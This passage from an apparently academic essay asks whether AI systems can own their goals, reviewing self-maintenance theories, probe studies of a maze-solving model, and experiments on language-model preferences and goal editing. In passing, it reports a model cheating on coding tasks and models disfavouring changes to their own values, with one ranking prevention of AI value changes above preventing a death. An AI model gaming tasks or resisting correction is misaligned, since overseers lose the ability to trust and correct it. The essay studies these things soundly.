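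If a parent's body gradually became indestructible and no longer needed food or air, it would be strange to conclude that her children's happiness had stopped mattering to her. A defender of the argument could reply that we cannot really imagine such a person, or that her concern is left over from her earlier life. But if concern can outlast the need to maintain oneself, having goals of one's own does not always require that need.

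### A robot that repairs itself

A robot that must recharge and repair itself seems to satisfy the second premise. Froese and Ziemke reply that a robot without power is still the same robot, and someone can switch it on again. A language model's weights likewise stay on a disk when nobody is running the model.

But this is true only because of how engineers build machines, and they could build one differently. Suppose a robot keeps its program and everything it has learned in memory that needs constant power, with no copy elsewhere. If its battery runs out, only its hardware will remain, much as a dead bacterium leaves its molecules behind. The robot still would not produce its own parts, so suppose it also has a workshop where it makes replacements for every part of itself and of the workshop. It would then come close to constitutive autonomy, which does not have to be chemical.

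Froese and Ziemke might object that an engineer designed this robot, since they want the designer to have no direct influence. But they also present autopoiesis as a test of what kind of system something is now, whatever its history. By that standard, having been built by an engineer should not disqualify the robot. The argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that today's machines have their own goals, but no reason to think engineers could never build one that does.

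### Simulated metabolism

Since the 1990s, researchers have run artificial-life programs such as Avida, in which digital organisms process nutrients for energy, reproduce and evolve. Some become predators or parasites. Roli and colleagues deny that these organisms truly maintain themselves, because the simulation is purely algorithmic and the organisms can use only the food sources that its designers made possible. But critics of the argument dispute the claim that an algorithm cannot maintain itself, so this objection cannot settle the question. Roli and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers have modelled the circular organisation of a living system in a programming language.

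A better reason to doubt that digital organisms maintain themselves is that the computer does the physical work. The hardware keeps the organism in memory, and the organism's "energy" is a number the program uses to determine whether to delete it. But a bacterium also relies on things it does not maintain, such as water and a suitable temperature. The answer depends on whether self-maintenance is a pattern of dependence, which a program might have, or a way of using matter and energy, which a simulated cell only represents. Enactive researchers disagree about this.

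### The functionalist reply

Functionalists reject the second premise. They hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays. A desire for food is whatever state arises when energy is low, combines with beliefs about where food is, and leads to a search for it. If a state in a robot plays the same role for electricity, the robot desires electricity, whether or not it would fall apart without power.

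Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, gives a version of this view in which agency comes in degrees. A system is more of an agent if it has better ways of representing goals and working out how to achieve them, and if it has ways of keeping its representations consistent and its behaviour unified. This is a demanding standard for current AI. A model that cheats on coding tasks but behaves well in conversation may lack unity of purpose, and giving it a metabolism would not obviously fix that.

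The functionalists get some support from List, who counts the success of explanations in terms of goals and beliefs as evidence of real agency. At the lowest level, we can describe a computer using only algorithms and hardware, just as we can describe a person using only chemical reactions and electrical signals. In both cases we may need a higher-level description to explain what the system does. List adds that the demand for explainable AI may give engineers a reason to build systems with stable goals and beliefs.

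This is a good answer to the objection that a machine cannot have goals because it is only running an algorithm, but it does less to show that the goals are the machine's own. We may need to mention the goal of reaching Ward 3 to explain a delivery robot's movements, but a full explanation also mentions the nurse who asked for the parcel. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the related complaint that List confuses the ability to function independently with the kind of free will that makes someone responsible, and warns that this confusion could let people blame their own decisions on algorithms.

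Roli and colleagues also appeal to explanation, preferring their theory because it accounts for an organism's ability to repair itself as well as its goals. That is an advantage when explaining bacteria, but it does not count against other explanations of goals in machines that never repair themselves. The self-maintenance account therefore explains why a fox's goals are its own more convincingly than it shows that only self-maintaining systems can have their own goals.

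### What follows for symbolic and learned robots

If the argument is sound, it applies equally to SHRDLU, MuZero and GPT-6 Astra. Replacing a robot's hand-written facts with a trained network might help it find its charger, but it would not change what happens to the robot when the battery runs out. Adding a better world model, a curiosity reward or a way to revise its goals would not change that either. If engineers built a robot that had to keep itself in existence, the argument would give no reason to prefer symbols or learned representations for controlling it.

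If the argument is right, having one's own goals is also separate from being intelligent. A bacterium has its own goals despite having hardly any intelligence, and a system that could do every human job might have no goals of its own. Roli and colleagues would reject the second possibility, because they think general intelligence requires a system to choose its own goals.

They suggest building robots or computers out of living cells as one way around the limits they see. The cells would maintain themselves. But if a conventional program steered them, the cells might have goals of their own while the robot as a whole had only its programmer's.

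## What evidence could show that a system has its own goals

An observer has to identify a robot's goal before judging whose goal it is. Watching what the robot does, the obvious method, can give the wrong answer even in very simple cases.

### A robot that avoids a corridor

Suppose the hospital's delivery robot always takes the west corridor, although the east one is shorter. It may have a goal of avoiding the east corridor, perhaps because its designers attached a penalty to entering it. Or it may have no such goal but predict that beds often block that corridor.

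If the robot picks the route with the lower expected cost, the cost of going east might be

C = t + k + (1 − p)b

Here t is the travel time, k is the penalty, p is the robot's estimate of the chance that the corridor is open, and b is the time it would lose by turning back. Say the east route takes 2 minutes, turning back would lose 6 and the west route takes 4. A robot that dislikes the corridor might have k = 3 and p = 1, which gives the east route a total of 5. A robot that only doubts the corridor is open might have k = 0 and p = 0.5, which also gives 5. Both go west, and their choices would still match however long the west route took.

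An observer could tell the two robots apart by showing both an empty corridor. The doubting robot's cost falls to 2, so it goes east, while the other robot still goes west. But this works only if both robots come to believe that the corridor is empty. A robot that had nothing against the corridor but had a faulty camera would also go west, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it disliked the corridor. An observer can identify a goal from behaviour only if they know, or can safely assume, what the robot believes. Even then, several goals may fit the behaviour, as they did for the CoinRun agent while the coin was always at the right-hand end.

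An observer can infer a system's beliefs from its choices, as in the theorem about general agents, only if the observer knows the system's goals. An observer who knows neither the beliefs nor the goals has to make assumptions or examine the system's internal workings.

Looking inside is easy if the robot has an explicit world model that it actually uses. The doubt would be an entry among its beliefs, and the penalty would be stored elsewhere. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, argue that most language-model agents have no such entries. Their knowledge is spread over prompts, weights, tools and control software, and at each step they have to work out again what the user wants. The paper recommends moving this knowledge into symbolic structures, including a lasting record of the goal. It predicts that this would make agents more reliable, but leaves testing to future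 work.

### A language model in a maze

Researchers have to infer a network's beliefs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model a complete text map of a maze, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and it had to move to a marked square one step at a time.

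The researchers first compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% in the smallest mazes to 79% in the largest, and from 100% in mazes with no internal walls to 67% in those with as many walls as possible. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model was not just heading in one direction, as the CoinRun agent did.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key to the mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few wasted moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress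 in games.

Next, they trained probes on the model's internal activity. One probe recovered a rough map. It identified the contents of about 70% of squares, and its estimates of the player's and the goal's positions were less than two steps off on average. Another probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves. After the model had reasoned, the probe got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat, though, because routes often continue in the same direction.

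The researchers used the decoded map to ask whether the model made mistakes because it wasn't pursuing the goal or because it was wrong about where things were. They treated the map as the model's beliefs and worked out the best moves on it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct on the decoded map.

This suggests that many of the mistakes came from false beliefs, but there are two reasons for caution. First, in a fairly open maze, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so even a random mistake has a good chance of being correct on a slightly inaccurate map. Second, if the decoded map were exactly what the model believed, its moves should fit that map better than the real maze, but 82.5% were correct on the decoded map and about 87% in the real maze. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing the probe to choose one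 square for the player and one for the goal. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate squares, but that also gives any move more chances to count as correct.

The study also edited the model's activity as if the player or the goal had moved. The model's choices changed only when the edits covered every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text. This evidence is much weaker than that from the Sokoban network, which followed edited plans. The model clearly carries information about its goal and surroundings, but the study doesn't establish that the decoded map guides its moves.

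### Is a goal only in the eye of the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise a definition that calls a system goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is trying to achieve some outcome. By that definition, a mouse that keeps moving towards cheese in a maze would count as wanting the cheese.

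Their main objection is that the mouse's behaviour fits many goals. It might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random pursues cheese as well as anything else would. If two mice are competing, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which soon becomes impractical to calculate.

Rajcic and Søgaard think it is hard to identify a system's goals by looking inside it, because systems can pursue the same goal through very different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well the observer's model fits the system.

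This conclusion seems too strong. An experimenter can put cheese in the empty maze, swap one piece for another, offer the mouse yellow wax or feed it beforehand. Each change helps distinguish between some of the candidate goals, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Some questions may remain, such as whether the mouse also wants cheese that it can eat only next week. But if nothing in its brain or behaviour answers them, the simplest explanation is that the mouse's goal is itself vague.

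The experiment with 1,000 networks doesn't add much support. We can often rearrange a network's units without changing what the network does, so raw weights are a poor guide to what it has learned. The Othello and Sokoban studies instead examined the networks' activity, and changed their behaviour by editing that activity. Running each small network on examples of both tasks would probably also have shown which one it had learned.

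Rajcic and Søgaard are right that every such measurement assumes a list of possible goals and some account of what the system believes. In the corridor example, a different assumption about beliefs leads us to infer a different goal. They accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state these assumptions. They also cite a study of mice whose brain activity tracked progress through a task without needing to represent the goal itself. Failing to find a stored goal with a probe is therefore weak evidence that a system has none.

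### Asking language models what they prefer

With a language model, researchers can also ask. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose one from each pair. They then gave every outcome x an average score μ and a spread σ to fit the formula

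P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If x scores 1, y scores 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives the model about a 76% chance of choosing x. If the formula predicts a model's choices well, the model behaves as if it ranked everything on one scale.

The fit improved as models got larger. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, whereas random choices would produce such cycles in 25%. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, these models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop meaningful and sometimes alarming value systems. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American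 lives for one Japanese life.

Later experiments suggest that such results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. The model favoured some countries over others when the scale had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair when a neutral option was added. The model may have learned to profess equality, in which case forcing a choice exposes a bias. But forcing a choice may also create a preference that the model would not otherwise act on.

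The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), swapping the order of two patients who needed a kidney changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice in 36% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 7%. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, which reduces this problem.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested coherence more strictly. A model that would rather save 100 animals than build a library should not choose the library over saving 1,000 animals. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a test if it never became less likely to choose an outcome as the outcome improved. Models passed 59.5% of the tests on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, passed 80.1%.

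The models ordered the versions correctly in about 97% of direct comparisons. The test is strict, because a drop of one choice in 20 is enough to fail, and the models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. But pass rates didn't rise steadily with model size. The small, medium and large GPT-5.4 models passed 25%, 54% and 41% of the tests without reasoning, and 58%, 74% and 59% with it.

Models' choices seem to depend more on the task around a question than on its exact wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical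 pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other differed by a factor of about two and a half between contexts. In a related test of how one model ranked countries, changing the context had a significant effect in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question had one in only 10%.

Context could also change the models' answers about themselves. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of them when given no context. It may have been guessing what a school essay ought to say, and Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate such guesses from changes in preference.

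*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports a "crystallized value core" in advanced models but warns that a model may switch between opposing views after tiny changes in wording. Overall, the evidence supports stable preferences between very different outcomes, such as curing Alzheimer's disease and nuclear war, but not a single scale precise enough to measure reliably how much a model values some lives relative to others.

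### From having a goal to owning it

Evidence that a system has a goal does not show that the goal is its own. A language model could have perfectly coherent preferences that it copied entirely from its training text. GPT-OSS-20B's goal in the maze came from the prompt. Its attraction to keys was probably an accident of training, which does not make it the model's own goal either.

Two of Mazeika and colleagues' findings bear more directly on whether a system's goals are its own. Larger models had more similar preferences, probably because they had trained on much of the same text, which suggests that the preferences came from outside the models. Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. This looks like attachment to their present values, but the models were only choosing between descriptions, and the researchers say the result does not show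 that models actively resist such changes.

The table lists what would count as evidence that a goal is the system's own, once researchers have established that the system has that goal. The origin row uses the milder version of the origin account, under which a goal is not the system's own if a designer or user chose it.

| Account | Evidence for ownership | Evidence against | Test on an explicit design | Test on a trained network |
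|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The goal stays the same when people change the instructions and rewards | The goal changes to match them | Easy if the program records where each goal came from | Possible by retraining, but hard to trace a goal to particular training text |
| Endorsement | The system approves of the goal on reflection, and its approval affects whether it keeps the goal | Approval changes with the wording of the question, or has no effect on behaviour | Easy to run, but most designs have no step that evaluates goals | Easy to ask for approval, hard to show that the approval does anything |
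| Revision | The system can change a final goal for reasons it can explain, and acts on the change later | Only reprogramming, retraining or a new instruction changes the goal | Easy to check the stored goals, though designers usually fix the final ones | Needs long trials, and it is hard to tell a final goal from a means |
| Authority | Nobody has the authority to direct or revoke the goal | Someone does | Check permissions and agreements | The same |
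| Self-maintenance | The system must keep itself in existence, and detects and corrects threats to itself | Someone can switch it off and later restart it unchanged | Examine the whole machine, including its hardware | The same |

The tests for endorsement and revision are hard for different reasons in the two kinds of system. The delivery robot has no procedure for judging its goals. A language model will readily discuss whether parcels are worth delivering, but it could write that a goal is worthless and go on pursuing it, so an observer has to find out whether the discussion influences what it does.

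### Changing the reward

Researchers could test where goals come from by training networks of the same design with different rewards. Suppose a game contains a coin, a key and a flag. One group of networks earns reward for reaching the coin, another for the key and a third for the flag. Each group contains ten networks with different random starting weights. After training, the researchers put the three objects in separate places and watch where each network goes.

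The training levels should come in two kinds. In the first, the objects always appear together, so all three groups receive the same reward at the same moments. Any preference shared by all the networks must then come from something other than the reward, such as their architecture or the look of the objects. In the second, the objects are sometimes apart, so the networks can learn which one earns the reward. If their goals then match the rewards, the designers chose those goals. If networks with the same reward end up with different goals, the likely cause is their random starting weights or chance events in training. Such goals would pass the origin test but might fail all the others.

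A similar experiment could examine GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to keys. Researchers could reward one copy for taking short routes and another for collecting keys, leave a third unchanged, and then test all three in the mazes with two equally short routes. A reward for short routes wouldn't favour either one, so if the first copy still preferred the key, its attraction would probably be left over from earlier training.

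The corridor problem would also arise here, because the model might collect keys in case it needs one later. Telling it that the maze has no doors would help show whether it collects keys for that reason or as a goal in itself. With an explicit planner, the experiment would be trivial, since anyone could change the line that states the goal and the planner would pursue the new one.

### Editing the goal

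Another experiment is to change a goal inside a system and see whether the system changes it back. Someone could replace "Ward 3" with "Ward 5" in the delivery robot while it was charging. An ordinary belief-desire-intention robot would go to Ward 5. A robot that kept a record of the nurse's request could detect the mismatch and restore "Ward 3", but it would be protecting the nurse's goal rather than one of its own.

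McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues ran a similar experiment on language models in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They asked a model to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, and kept adding activity associated with an unrelated topic, such as body positions. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off, wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of cases, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without interference.

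The off-topic text already in the answer probably triggered the model's corrections. When the researchers started an undisturbed copy's answer with the same off-topic text, the copy corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the disturbed model did. How the disturbed model stayed on topic afterwards is harder to explain. With the interference still on, its text scored 8.7 for relevance without help, 30.4 after a passage of ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after it had corrected itself. Recent on-topic text therefore explains only about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism.

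The experiment shows that a language model can sometimes resist interference, but it provides little evidence about whether the model has its own goals. The interference changed the model's topic, and the model could reread the original question in the prompt. A better test would use a goal that appears nowhere in the prompt or the agent's notes, such as an attraction to keys. Researchers would find the activity that represents this goal, reverse it and leave the edit in place. For comparison, they would make an equally large edit to something unrelated to the goal. They would then check whether the agent reported a change before it showed in its behaviour, whether the old behaviour returned, and whether the agent tried to preserve that behaviour, for example by writing itself a note.

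Restoring the goal would not be enough to show that the agent owns it. A thermostat restores the temperature, and networks sometimes compensate automatically when researchers disable a layer. The evidence would be more convincing if the agent gave reasons for restoring the goal and a good argument could persuade it to accept the change. On the revision account, restoring the goal whatever anyone said would count against ownership. It would also be a practical problem, since developers may need to correct a model's goals.

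An agent might not try to restore a changed goal even if that goal had been its own. Paul, the father whose selfish values scientists replaced overnight, did not try to get them back, because the scientists had also implanted the values he used to judge the change. Researchers would therefore need to change one goal without changing the values the agent uses to judge it, and nobody yet knows how to separate the two inside a large network.
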